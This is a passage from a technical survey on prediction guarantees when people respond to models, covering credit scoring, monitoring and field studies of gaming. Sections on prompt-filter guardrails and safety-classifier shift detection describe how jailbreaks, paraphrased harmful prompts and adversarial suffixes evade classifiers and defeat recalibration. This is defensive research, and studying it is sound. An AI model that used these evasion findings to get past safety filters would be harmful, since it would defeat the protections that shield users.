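The two hard environments also pose little immediate danger. Retraining moves the prediction by only 0.0005 per round, so the lender would need 999 rounds to get from 50% to the upper stable point, and could calibrate on current data in the meantime. When Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated these environments with b = 0.5/n, their algorithm failed in every run with 5,000 or more observations, nearly always by returning both outcomes. If its prediction was still near 50%, returning both was correct for the population at the time.

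The impossibility applies to the coverage of the particular set the lender returns, whereas the usual conformal guarantee is for coverage averaged over calibration samples. A lender could achieve average coverage of 90% in both environments by returning "repays" alone in a random tenth of cases and both outcomes in the rest, but these sets would be useless. Multicalibration, which requires predicted probabilities to be right on average within many groups, can be achieved at any L.

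The threshold of 1 depends on how the distance between models is measured. Doubling all these distances would give the two hard environments L = 0.5 but leave them just as hard to tell apart. The threshold makes sense when predictions and outcomes share a scale, as predicted and actual repayment rates do. In the normal model, L is the slope of the response, and the total variation distance is only about 0.4L per unit of θ. A slope of 1.2 therefore gives a total variation sensitivity of about 0.48, even though retraining moves away from the stable point. Mahrous and Di Pietro advise developers to estimate L in pilot deployments. A lender that finds a total variation sensitivity below 1 should still check separately that retraining converges.

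### The cost in data below the limit

When L is below 1, the response magnifies estimation errors. If the lender misjudges the constant 0.3 in the simple model by 0.01, its estimate of the stable point is off by 0.02 at L = 0.5 and by 0.1 at L = 0.9. Sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of records, so the error at the stable point is of order 1/((1 − L)√n). Matching the accuracy possible with a population that does not respond takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as many records. This factor is 4 at L = 0.5, about 11 at L = 0.7 and 100 at L = 0.9.

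Mahrous and Di Pietro show that retraining can achieve this rate, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is well behaved and the lender discards the early models and averages the later ones. The bound for their method for more general losses grows as 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 at L = 0.9.

They also state that no informative procedure can do better than 1/(1 − L)². Their proof covers only procedures that never return the full set of outcomes, although they state the theorem more broadly. If the target miss rate is 10%, a procedure could offset about one percentage point of excess misses by returning the full set in a random tenth of cases.

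In simulations of the normal model, Mahrous and Di Pietro looked for the smallest sample that kept the excess below 2 percentage points. The result was roughly

107/(1 − L)² + 97

records, or about 200 at L = 0 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. This is a sixfold increase rather than an elevenfold one, because part of the cost is the same at every L. The simulations behind this formula stopped at L = 0.7, so they do not test the factor of 100 at L = 0.9.

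Some of the increase may come from dividing the data among more rounds. On the schedule used in the proof, 1,290 records at L = 0.7 would cover 43 rounds of 30 records each. With only 30 calibration records, coverage varies by about 5 percentage points from sample to sample, even if the model is exactly at the stable point.

A second test simulated manipulation by applicants in the public credit dataset that Li and colleagues used to test their method. As manipulation grew stronger, intervals calibrated on the original records fell well below the 90% target. The retrained and recalibrated model stayed close to the target, but its intervals were much wider when manipulation was strong. The study did not include a lender that keeps its original model and recalibrates once after release, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from retraining.

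### When there is no stable model to find

Suppose a bank offers debt counselling to all borrowers whenever its predicted default rate exceeds 25%, and that 10% of borrowers default with counselling and 40% without it. If the bank predicts 40%, it offers counselling and observes 10%. After retraining, it predicts 10%, offers no counselling and observes 40%. No single prediction is stable, and retraining alternates between 10% and 40% forever.

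Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that such jumps are common because doctors and schools often act when a prediction passes a threshold. They let the developer choose at random among several models. The bank could predict exactly 25% half the time, which leads to 40% defaults, and slightly more than 25% the other half, which leads to 10%. Defaults then average 25%. The mixture is stable because no fixed prediction would have had a noticeably lower squared error on the combined data, but each prediction is wrong by 15 percentage points. Conformal sets calibrated on the combined data would have the stated coverage only on average over the random choice of model.

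Stable mixtures exist however people respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that any online learning method produces one if its average loss approaches that of the best fixed model. Farina and Perdomo's method needs about d log(1/ε) releases to produce a mixture within ε of stable, where d is the number of model parameters, while earlier methods needed a power of 1/ε. If the loss is strongly convex and ρ is at most 1, the average of the models in the mixture is itself approximately stable.

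This does not contradict the impossibility at L = 1, because Farina and Perdomo require only a model whose loss is close to the minimum on its own data. In the two hard environments, every prediction from 0 to 1 has a loss within b² of that minimum. An approximately stable model is therefore easy to find, but its population may be very different from the one at the exact stable point.

*On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ρ is above 1, finding a single approximately stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which there is no known efficient algorithm. This is true even for squared error and a linear response. The difficulty arises in models with many parameters. In the one-parameter example with L = 1.2, the lender could find the stable point, −1.5, by releasing two models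 and drawing a line through the two mean outcomes.

### Slow convergence and outside change

The transfer theorem does not cover the rounds before retraining settles. In the simple model with L = 0.9, if the lender trains and calibrates its first model on old data, the mean outcome moves from 0.3 to 0.57 after release and coverage falls to 88.8%. If the constant were 1.5 instead of 0.3, the mean would move by 1.35 and coverage would fall to 61%. If each round required a two-year wait for outcomes, the 33 rounds in the table would take 66 years.

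The population would also change for other reasons over such a period. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture, where a share w of the data comes from outside, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the current stable point by at most (1 − w)ρ instead of ρ. With ρ = 1.2 and w = 0.25, this bound is 0.9, so outside data can make retraining converge where it otherwise might not.

But the stable point moves when the outside data change. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with using each period's stable model, is at most proportional to the model's initial distance from the stable point plus the stable point's total movement. In the simple model with L = 0.9 and w = 0.2, if the outside mean rises by 0.1 per round, the stable point rises by about 0.07 per round and the retrained model ends up about 0.26 below it. But the model's prediction is only about 0.07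 below the mean outcome of its own population, so calibrating on recent data would still work fairly well.

The theorem also requires a finite sensitivity in total variation distance, which rules out cases like the crowd at a cutoff. Mahrous and Di Pietro derive this sensitivity from the assumption that each person's response changes smoothly with the model, but the derivation works only if people's features are smoothly distributed. For example, if scores are whole numbers and a tiny change in the model raises every score by a tiny amount, every applicant moves to a score nobody had before, and the total variation distance is 1.

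### Guardrails and the prompts they provoke

Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, apply the idea of a stable point to a filter for malicious prompts. The filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a prompt inside a language model, and blocks the prompt if the sum is negative. In each round, the defender collects prompts that people wrote in response to the current filter, then chooses the smallest weights that classify every prompt correctly by a margin of at least 1.

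For a filter with ten weights, 311 prompts are enough to be 95% sure that at most 5% of further prompts from the same source will fail this test. This guarantee covers prompts that people wrote in response to the old filter. It also covers the prompts that the new filter will receive, but only at an equilibrium, where retraining returns the same filter. Zhu and Han prove that an equilibrium exists if, among other conditions, people's responses change continuously with the filter. The process converges if a change in one filter always causes a smaller change in the next and the sample size grows slowly from round to round. In their numerical example, the weights settled quickly.

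However, the response in their formula has the wrong sign for an attacker who wants to avoid detection. It makes malicious prompts easier to recognise, which helps the filter settle. Suppose instead that a filter has a single weight v, harmless prompts have a signal of 2 and malicious ones a signal of −2, and attackers move their signal towards the harmless side by a·v. The next weight is then 1/(2 − av). With a = 0.75, the weights run 0.5, 0.62, 0.65 and settle at 0.67. With a = 1.2, they run 0.5, 0.71, 0.88, 1.05, 1.36 and 2.69, after which the malicious prompts have a positive signal and no weight separates them from the harmless ones. A defender therefore can't assume that retraining will reach an equilibrium.

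Even at an equilibrium, a filter could miss every malicious prompt and stay within the 5% limit if fewer than 5% of prompts are malicious.

### Stable models that are bad

Suppose a bank charges everyone a high interest rate whenever its predicted default rate exceeds 25%. At the high rate 40% of borrowers default, and at the low rate 10% do. Predictions of 10% and 40% are both stable. A bank that starts with a cautious prediction of 30% charges the high rate, observes 40% defaults and concludes that it was not cautious enough. Retraining then keeps producing the 40% prediction, and a conformal guarantee calibrated on these borrowers is valid. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data never contradict the model. The bank would discover the better outcome only by trying the low rate, and its data give it no reason to try.

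*Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics* (Banihashem, Collina and colleagues, 2026) studies this lack of exploration in a simplified model where an AI system and its users want the same thing. The users adapt their prompts, and the developer retrains on the resulting conversations without trying alternatives. In every version of the problem, the system has some chance of settling on a worse outcome than it could have reached. In some versions, it ends up worse than it started.

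Competition can cause a similar problem when several platforms each learn only from the users who choose them. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) shows that the platforms' models can converge to arbitrarily poor performance on the whole population, even when a model that serves everyone well exists. A lender could then have 90% coverage among its own customers and much lower coverage among its competitors' customers.

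## Correcting the threshold as outcomes arrive

Retraining a model until it settles can take years, and the stable model may be a bad one. A developer who quickly learns whether each prediction was right can instead adjust the threshold after every case. Gibbs and Candès give a rule for this in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) and prove a guarantee that requires no assumption about how the data arise.

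### The update and its proof

The lender replaces the fixed error rate α with a working level αₜ that changes from round to round. In round t, its threshold is the quantile of the calibration scores at level 1 − αₜ. If αₜ is below 0, the prediction set contains every outcome, and if αₜ is above 1, the set is empty. When the lender learns the true outcome, it computes

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where missₜ is 1 if the set left out the true outcome and 0 if it did not, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.001, which narrows the next set slightly. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss.

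The proof adds up these changes.

1. The level always stays between −η and 1 + η. Each step is shorter than η, and once the level is below 0, the set contains everything, so the next result is a hit and the level rises. Above 1, the empty set guarantees a miss and the level falls.
2. After T rounds, the level is α₁ + η(αT − number of misses).
3. The average error therefore differs from α by exactly (α₁ − αₜ₊₁)/(ηT), with t = T. By step 1, this is at most (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + η)/(ηT) in either direction.

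With η = 0.01, 10,000 rounds and a starting level of 0.1, the bound is 0.91/100, so the average error is within about 0.9 percentage points of the 10% target. The limit on excess errors is tighter because the final level is at least −0.01. The average error can exceed the target by at most 0.11 percentage points, so there are at most 1,011 misses.

The proof doesn't depend on how the outcomes arise, so it still holds when people watch the system and choose their inputs to defeat it. If they could cause a miss whenever the set left anything out, they could cause 12 in a row from the starting level. This would push the level below 0, and from then on they could cause only about one miss every ten rounds.

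The rule also reacts fairly quickly if outcomes arrive promptly. When applicants raise the lender's predictions by u = 1, ordinary intervals miss 26% of outcomes. Ignoring random fluctuations, the rule with η = 0.01 widens the margin from 1.645 to 2.17 over about 90 outcomes, which lowers the miss rate to 12%. A larger η speeds this up but makes the interval width less steady.

Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks. With a fixed level, coverage sometimes fell far below 90% for long periods, including for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive rule kept two-year average coverage near the target for all 12 stocks. Nobody was trading against these intervals, so the test shows how the rule handles drift rather than user adaptation.

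### What an average over time leaves out

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this guarantee weaker than the usual one because coverage holds only on average over the stream of data. The guarantee does not apply to any particular person or day. Like ordinary coverage, it can hold even when the prediction sets nearly always miss the outcomes of a small group.

The average also does not reflect how much harm each miss causes. In the following sequence, η is 0.05 and a borrower waits to submit a large fraudulent application until a run of hits has narrowed the interval.

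| Round | Level αₜ | Margin | Size of error | Loan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 1.645 | 0.5 | $1,000 | Hit |
| 5 | 0.120 | 1.555 | 0.5 | $1,000 | Hit |
| 9 | 0.140 | 1.476 | 0.5 | $1,000 | Hit |
| 10 | 0.145 | 1.457 | 1.5 | $100,000 | Miss |
| 11 | 0.100 | 1.645 | 0.5 | $1,000 | Hit |

The fraudulent application falls outside the interval in round 10, though the interval in round 1 would have covered it. If these ten rounds repeat forever, the error rate is exactly 10%, but the misses account for 92% of the money lent.

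The update also requires the true outcome soon after each decision. A lender that decides 5,000 applications a year and waits two years to see who repays makes 10,000 decisions before its first correction. At u = 1, about 2,600 of the intervals for those decisions would miss the true outcome, instead of 1,000.

Finally, the sets need not be informative. Perdomo and Recht (2025) point out in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* that a forecaster can reach any target coverage without looking at any outcomes. For 90% coverage, it can return the full set of possible outcomes nine times, then an empty set, and repeat. Adaptive conformal inference ends up doing nearly the same when users can make every informative set miss, returning nine full sets and then one that misses.

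### Forecasts that correct past errors

Defensive forecasting, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed in 2005, applies the same idea to probabilities. The forecaster chooses each prediction to offset earlier errors, whatever happens next. In the simplest version that Perdomo and Recht describe, each outcome y is 0 or 1. The forecaster keeps a running total S of the past errors y − p, where p is the forecast, and forecasts 1 if S is positive and 0 otherwise.

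Each round changes S² by 2S(y − p) + (y − p)². The first term is never positive, because a forecast of 1 can only be too high and a forecast of 0 can only be too low. The second term is at most 1. After T rounds, S² is therefore at most T, so the average forecast differs from the average outcome by at most 1/√T, or one percentage point after 10,000 rounds. This is true even if someone chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast.

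If the first forecast is 0, this procedure repeats the previous outcome each time. A lender that predicted certain repayment after every repaid loan and certain default after every default would match the average repayment rate almost perfectly, but its forecasts would be of little use for individual applicants.

More demanding versions give extra weight to past errors on similar people and similar forecasts. The forecaster looks for a probability at which the weighted errors cancel. This can make forecasts multicalibrated, meaning right on average within many groups.

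Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, extends this property to outcomes that respond to the forecast. A predictor is performatively multicalibrated if the average of

c(x, p)(y − p)

is close to zero for every test c in a chosen collection, where y is the outcome after people have responded to p. A test might equal 1 for self-employed applicants and 0 for everyone else.

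Simon, and separately Grunberg and Modigliani, showed in 1954 that forecasts can influence the event they predict and still be right on average, but they gave no efficient way to find such forecasts. Perdomo's method runs a defensive forecaster for n rounds and records how people respond to each forecast. The final predictor then picks one of the n past prediction rules at random for each new person. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, even if a tiny change in the forecast causes a large change in the outcome. The method therefore covers cases like the bank that offers debt counselling only when predicted defaults exceed 25%.

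With ten tests, 100,000 outcomes and δ = 0.05, the error on each test is at most about 0.04. The average forecast for a group that makes up a fifth of applicants can still be off by almost 20 percentage points, because the test averages over everyone. The theorem also assumes that people's features stay the same, so it covers borrowers who default because of a high interest rate but not those who game the application.

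Perdomo also shows that a predictor that passes suitable tests is approximately performatively stable, but it may still be a poor model. In one example, an event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. A random mixture of 0.5 and a very slightly higher forecast passes every test that varies smoothly with p. Its squared error is 0.25, the worst possible in this example, while always forecasting 0 would give an error of 0.01.

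*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* aims for an optimal model rather than a stable one. It finds that the complexity of directly extending multicalibration to this problem grows exponentially with the number of possible predictions.

These results are consistent with the theorem by Mahrous and Di Pietro that rules out a general guarantee of useful prediction sets when L is 1 or more. Calibrated probabilities only have to be right on average. A forecast of 50% can be calibrated, but a prediction set with 90% coverage must then contain both outcomes. Adaptive conformal inference can also meet its coverage target by returning sets that contain every possible outcome.

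### Detecting a harmful change

A developer can also leave the threshold alone and test continually whether the guarantee still holds. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate is unsuitable because repeating it every day will eventually produce a false alarm. Conformal test martingales avoid this problem by treating the test as a series of bets.

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure. For each new case, the developer computes a conformal p-value, which is the share of scores at least as large as the new one, with ties broken at random. If the data are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An imaginary bettor starts with $1 and, before each case, bets on whether the p-value will be high or low. For example, a bet on low values multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5 − p, which averages 1 if the data are exchangeable.

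Because the bets are fair, the chance that the wealth ever reaches c dollars is at most 1/c, so a developer who raises an alarm at $100 has at most a 1% chance of a false alarm, however long the monitoring continues. In the running example with u = 1, large errors become more common and p-values tend to be low. A bettor who always bets on low values would typically reach $100 after about 55 outcomes.

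This test can also raise an alarm over a harmless change in who applies. Prinster and colleagues give the calibration scores importance weights so that the test adjusts to mild changes in the inputs. For a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a moderate increase in young patients need not trigger an alarm. A patient population much older than the one in the training data should trigger one, and so should a new microbe that is especially severe in children. The theory also needs a technical condition that early versions of the paper omitted.

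A second test uses only the inputs and helps identify the cause of an alarm. If the weighted test raises an alarm but the inputs look unchanged, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. Gaming changes both the inputs and that relationship at once, so this procedure could misclassify it as an extreme change in who applies. The weighted test also needs outcomes, as does an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a model's risk directly. Prinster and colleagues consider the earlier method slower to detect harmful changes.

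### When predictions change treatment

Outcomes that arrive quickly can still mislead a developer if the prediction affected them. In *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*, Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2024) study a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Clinicians see the prediction and decide whether to schedule a follow-up appointment after five days.

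The hospital wants to check how many flagged patients would return if they got no follow-up, but it can observe this only for patients who did not get one. If half of 100 flagged patients have an 80% risk and half have a 40% risk, the true rate is 60%. Suppose clinicians arrange a follow-up for 40 of the high-risk patients and 10 of the others. Among the remaining 50, the expected rate is only 48%. The model seems to have become less accurate, although only the clinicians' behavior has changed.

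The hospital can correct this by weighting each remaining patient by one divided by the probability of receiving no follow-up. That probability is 20% in the high-risk half and 80% in the other half, so the weights are 5 and 1.25, and the weighted rate is again 60%. The correction fails if clinicians follow up every high-risk patient, because there is then no data on what happens to these patients without follow-up. It also requires the hospital to know what the clinicians based their decisions on. Assigning follow-ups at random removes this requirement, but some high-risk patients would then receive no follow-up.

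Feng and colleagues compare three things a hospital could monitor:

- the average accuracy of positive and negative predictions
- the same accuracy within chosen groups
- whether the predicted risk is too extreme for any kind of patient

Average accuracy is the easiest measure to interpret, but it can hide a decline in one group. A check for overconfidence can detect problems sooner, but a very small group can trigger the alarm. The model may also have been overconfident about that group from the start. Patients may also join or leave a hospital system because of how its model performs.

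### Recalibrating safety classifiers

A classifier that screens prompts to a language model usually does not receive the correct labels in real time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) therefore tests whether unlabelled prompts are enough to detect a change and recalibrate. Guardrail certificates computed before release do not include such a correction.

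The monitor compared the latest 100 or 200 classifier scores with scores from the start of the stream, and raised an alarm if the two distributions differed too much. Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased harmful prompts, known jailbreaks and adversarial suffixes (strings that an algorithm optimises to fool a classifier). In 694 tests, the alarm came after the change and a comparison stream without a change triggered no alarm. The other 106 involved false alarms rather than missed changes. With a window of 100 scores, the monitor took about 40 prompts on average to detect the change.

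This test was fairly easy because the stream switched suddenly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Harmless traffic from several sources was harder, and raised the false-alarm rate for one classifier, a fine-tuned version of DeBERTa, from 4.3% to 23.4%. A separate test used 22 prompts with suffixes optimised against DeBERTa. DeBERTa's monitor missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, since prompts that fool the classifier get the same low scores as harmless ones. With so few prompts, the monitor for another classifier, Llama Guard 3, also missed the change in most runs.

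After an alarm, Leong recalibrated with importance weights. Like Tibshirani and colleagues, Leong estimated the weights with a simple classifier. The target coverage was 90%.

| Classifier and change | Coverage before recalibration | Coverage after recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, paraphrases | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| DeBERTa, adversarial suffixes | 58.5% | 60.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, paraphrases | 17.5% | 19% |
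| ShieldGemma, paraphrases | 19% | 19.5% |

Recalibration worked well only for DeBERTa on paraphrases and known jailbreaks. For the other three classifiers, the estimated weights came out equal under every change tested, and so corrected nothing. Each classifier represents a prompt by hundreds or thousands of numbers. With only a few hundred prompts, the simple classifier that estimated the weights could separate old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the smallest weight allowed.

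Compressing the representations to 32 numbers partly solved the problem. On known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not repeat this test for the other changes. With 128 numbers, the weights collapsed again for both classifiers.

Even the successful cases have no guarantee. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the new ones were labelled harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and importance weights on inputs cannot correct for that in general. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets. A set that contains both "safe" and "unsafe" always includes the true label but is uninformative, and some of the improvement may have come from such sets.

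### Limiting the worst outcomes

A chatbot can have a low average toxicity and still give a few extremely harmful replies. If 990 of 1,000 replies have a toxicity of 0 and ten have the maximum of 1, the average is only 0.01, but the average among the worst 1% is 1. *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the online approach to limit this tail average, known as conditional value-at-risk.

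The proof for adaptive conformal inference does not carry over directly, because which replies count as the worst depends on all the others. Chen and colleagues use a formula that turns the tail average into an ordinary one. For the worst tenth of replies, they choose a cutoff s and compute

s + 10 × (average amount by which toxicity exceeds s),

where replies below the cutoff count as zero. The smallest value over all cutoffs equals the tail average, so any other cutoff gives an overestimate. After each reply, their method improves its estimate of the best cutoff. It also makes the filter stricter if the latest value of the formula was above the target α, and looser if it was below.

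For any sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent who knows the current setting, the tail average after T replies exceeds α by at most C/√T, where C is a constant. C can be large. For the worst tenth of replies, the ​constants in the proof limit the excess only to about 0.3 after 10,000 replies and 0.03 after a million, on a toxicity scale from 0 to 1. For ordinary average losses, the bound on the excess shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T.

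The method also needs a toxicity score for every reply. An automatic scorer can provide one immediately, whereas loan outcomes take a long time to arrive. But the guarantee then limits the scores rather than the harm, so users can get around it by finding toxic text that the scorer rates as harmless.

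## How strongly people respond in practice and what weakens the response

Several repairs require a limit on how strongly people respond, such as the margin τ for each loosening step or the sensitivity L for retraining. In most tests so far, researchers simulated the response, so they knew its size. Field studies have measured real responses, but usually in other units.

### Poverty scores in Colombia and Indonesia

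From 1994, Colombian municipalities interviewed households and gave each family a poverty score from 0 to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or below qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, examined the records of about 18 million people. Some time after July 1997, municipal officials received the formula for the score. From 1998, the number of families at each score dropped sharply just above 47, and the drop grew until 2003. National household surveys, in which nobody gained from a low score, show no such drop.

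Camacho and Conover also searched for families in the same municipality and month with almost identical answers. They flagged about 415,000 people, of whom 97% had scores below 47, compared with half of the people in a national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people on a single day and gave all of them a score of 31. The flagged records are only about 2% of the total, but the search could find only copied answers, so it gives little indication of the full extent of manipulation.

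Officials probably did much of this themselves. The drop at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, which suggests that some politicians traded eligibility for votes. A lender that considers only its applicants' incentives could similarly overlook brokers or employees who gain from each approved loan.

People responded much less in a nationwide experiment in Indonesia, described in *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests* by Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and SIM cards to its poverty census of 25 million households. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported fewer televisions, but the difference then faded. Television sales and SIM card ownership did not change. Households couldn't tell from the question how much owning a television affected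 their eligibility, whereas the Colombian officials had the exact formula. This may partly explain why the response was weaker in Indonesia.

### A paid experiment in Kenya

Digital lenders in Kenya score applicants by how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, imitated such a system with an app that recorded the phone use of 1,557 people in Nairobi. They measured how easily people could change each behavior by offering random weekly rewards, such as 12 shillings (12 US cents) for every incoming call. They estimated that a reward of one cent per action produces about 29 extra outgoing texts a week, but only two extra outgoing calls and about one extra incoming call. People at the 90th percentile of ease of manipulation could change their behavior twice as easily as those at the 10th.

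The researchers then offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use made the app guess, for example, that they had a high income. They compared a standard rule, fitted to ordinary phone use, with one that also accounted for the measured manipulation costs. Some participants saw the formula and a calculator for their earnings, while others saw only what the app was trying to guess. The table shows the typical payment error, averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to guess.

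| Rule | Formula hidden | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Adjusted for manipulation | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised the error by 23%. The adjusted rule, when disclosed, had an error only 9% above that of the hidden standard rule. If a lender had calibrated 90% intervals before disclosure and its errors were normally distributed, a 23% increase would lower coverage to about 82%, and a 9% increase to about 87%.

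The experiment measured pure gaming, because making more calls for a week doesn't raise a person's income. Normal phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income. The stakes were also low, at no more than $10 a week, so real borrowers might try harder.

Measured costs also did not reliably predict the size of the damage. The predicted error for the disclosed standard rule was $7.78, far above the actual $4.64, while the prediction for the adjusted rule was $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. A developer could therefore use such costs to choose between rules, but would need a further test before using them in a guarantee.

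### Drivers and chatbot users

Partly automated cars check whether drivers are paying attention, and drivers learn how the check works. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In one, 14 people who had never used Tesla's Autopilot drove with it for a month. The system reminded them to pay attention when it did not detect their hands on the wheel, and escalated the warnings if they did not respond.

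Between the first and fourth weeks, initial reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26%, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. Drivers looked away and took both hands off the wheel more often around the reminders, because they had learned how quickly they needed to nudge the wheel to satisfy the sensor. Escalated warnings therefore fell even though drivers were not paying more attention to the road.

The second study followed 29 drivers of a Volvo with a similar system. Two of three groups became more distracted in the second half of the month, while the third was distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. The groups used different software versions, but the researchers had also changed how they recruited drivers, so they could not attribute the differences to the software.

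Chatbot users also change what they submit. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The share that stated the requested action, rather than leaving the model to infer it, fell by 14.9 percentage points. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) reports that later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. When models learned to follow instructions from one set of real prompts, that ability did not automatically carry over to other sets.

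These trends may come mostly from new users rather than from existing users who adapt. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found strong trends across all users of Bing Copilot and in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, but comparatively little change in individual users. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 140,000 sessions from 7,955 people and found that habits form early and then stabilise, although users also respond to new model versions. However, some changes continue with repeated use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants volunteered more information in later sessions with a chatbot. A privacy filter tested only on first sessions would therefore be tested on less personal information than it would later have to handle.

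For a guarantee, it matters whether individuals adapt or the mix of users changes. A list of ways each person might rewrite a prompt does not cover the arrival of new kinds of users, but importance weights can account for it as long as the correct answer to a given prompt stays the same.

### Estimating the response

Random assignment can separate the response from everything else that changes after release, which the German study of job seekers could not do. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), 2,059 people tried to recreate a target image with one of three image generators, chosen at random and without their knowledge. Apart from chance, any difference between the groups' prompts must come from the generators.

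A lender could use the same design to estimate τ. Suppose it applies thresholds 0.1 apart to two random groups of 1,000 applicants each and waits for them to respond. It then calculates the looser threshold's loss in both groups. If the loss is 12% among people who faced the looser threshold and 10% among the others, the response adds 0.02 to the loss for a step of 0.1, or 0.2 per unit. Because of sampling error, the 95% upper limit is about 0.43, so the lender should set τ to at least 0.43 rather than 0.2. With thresholds 0.01 apart, the sampling error per unit would be ten times as large.

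Such an experiment can show that L is large but cannot prove that it is small, because L covers all pairs of models and the lender has tested only one pair. Applicants in different groups may also tell each other what they have learned, which makes the groups look more alike. Assigning whole regions at random, as in Indonesia, reduces this problem but leaves fewer independent units to compare. A lender that plans to release its model everywhere could release it region by region in random order and compare regions that have the model with those that do not have it yet. A recession that hit all regions equally would then not distort the estimate.

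If everyone already faces a model, researchers can't observe anyone's original behavior. In a 2026 online appendix, Björkegren and colleagues show how to estimate original behavior and manipulation costs by randomly varying the existing model's weights. These estimates depend more heavily on the assumed form of people's response than they would if original behavior were observed. The method also works when each person appears only once, as many loan applicants do, although individual estimates are then noisier.

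Asking people to predict responses is cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to rewards, but the correlation between predicted and measured costs was only 0.30. In simulations, a rule based on the predictions still achieved about four-fifths of the possible improvement for income, but none for intelligence.

### Separating the response from other drift

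Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose a test for whether a model causes drift. The test divides the range of a feature into blocks and gives every case in a block the same prediction, whatever the model would have predicted. After a fixed number of cases, it swaps the blocks' predictions. If predictions attract or repel cases, the number of cases in each block should rise and fall with the swaps. Most drift from other causes would not follow this pattern.

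In simulations with 100,000 cases, the test usually detected strong responses even when the data also drifted for other reasons. A standard drift detector also found the responses but could not distinguish them from other drift. The new test raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs in some settings, although its nominal significance level was 1%. It also failed on credit card data in which only 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. Gower-Winter and colleagues simulated the responses because they knew of no real dataset with a confirmed response.

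The test also requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be hard to justify for loans or medical diagnoses. It only shows whether people respond, so a developer would still need to estimate L. It can also miss a response that has already ended. When a simulated classifier handled even a quarter of the cases, the population settled quickly and detection became less reliable.

### Why a pilot may understate the response

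The Colombian scores had been in use for about three years before officials received the formula, and a pilot that ended before that would have found no clear drop at 47. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that, in an earlier study of Volvo's system, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of inattention over the first month of use. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback effects may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

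People also share what they learn. Suppose 1% of applicants know at release how to raise the lender's prediction by u = 1, and this share doubles every month. After three months, 8% know, and average coverage has fallen from 90% to about 89%, a drop that is easy to miss in a sample of 1,000 outcomes. After six months, 64% know, and coverage is about 80%. A pilot with few users may never show the larger drop, because people have little reason to publish advice about a model that affects so few applicants.

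A few determined people can learn a rule on everyone else's behalf. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards over several months to study a digital lender's approvals. He worked out the rule, took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

A cautious developer would therefore disclose the rule to some pilot users, reward them for finding weaknesses, and continue the pilot until users' response stops growing. Even this cannot reproduce everything that happens after a full release. In ordinary chatbot use, people form habits early, so a short pilot may be less misleading if its users resemble later ones.

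### Who pays for weakening the response

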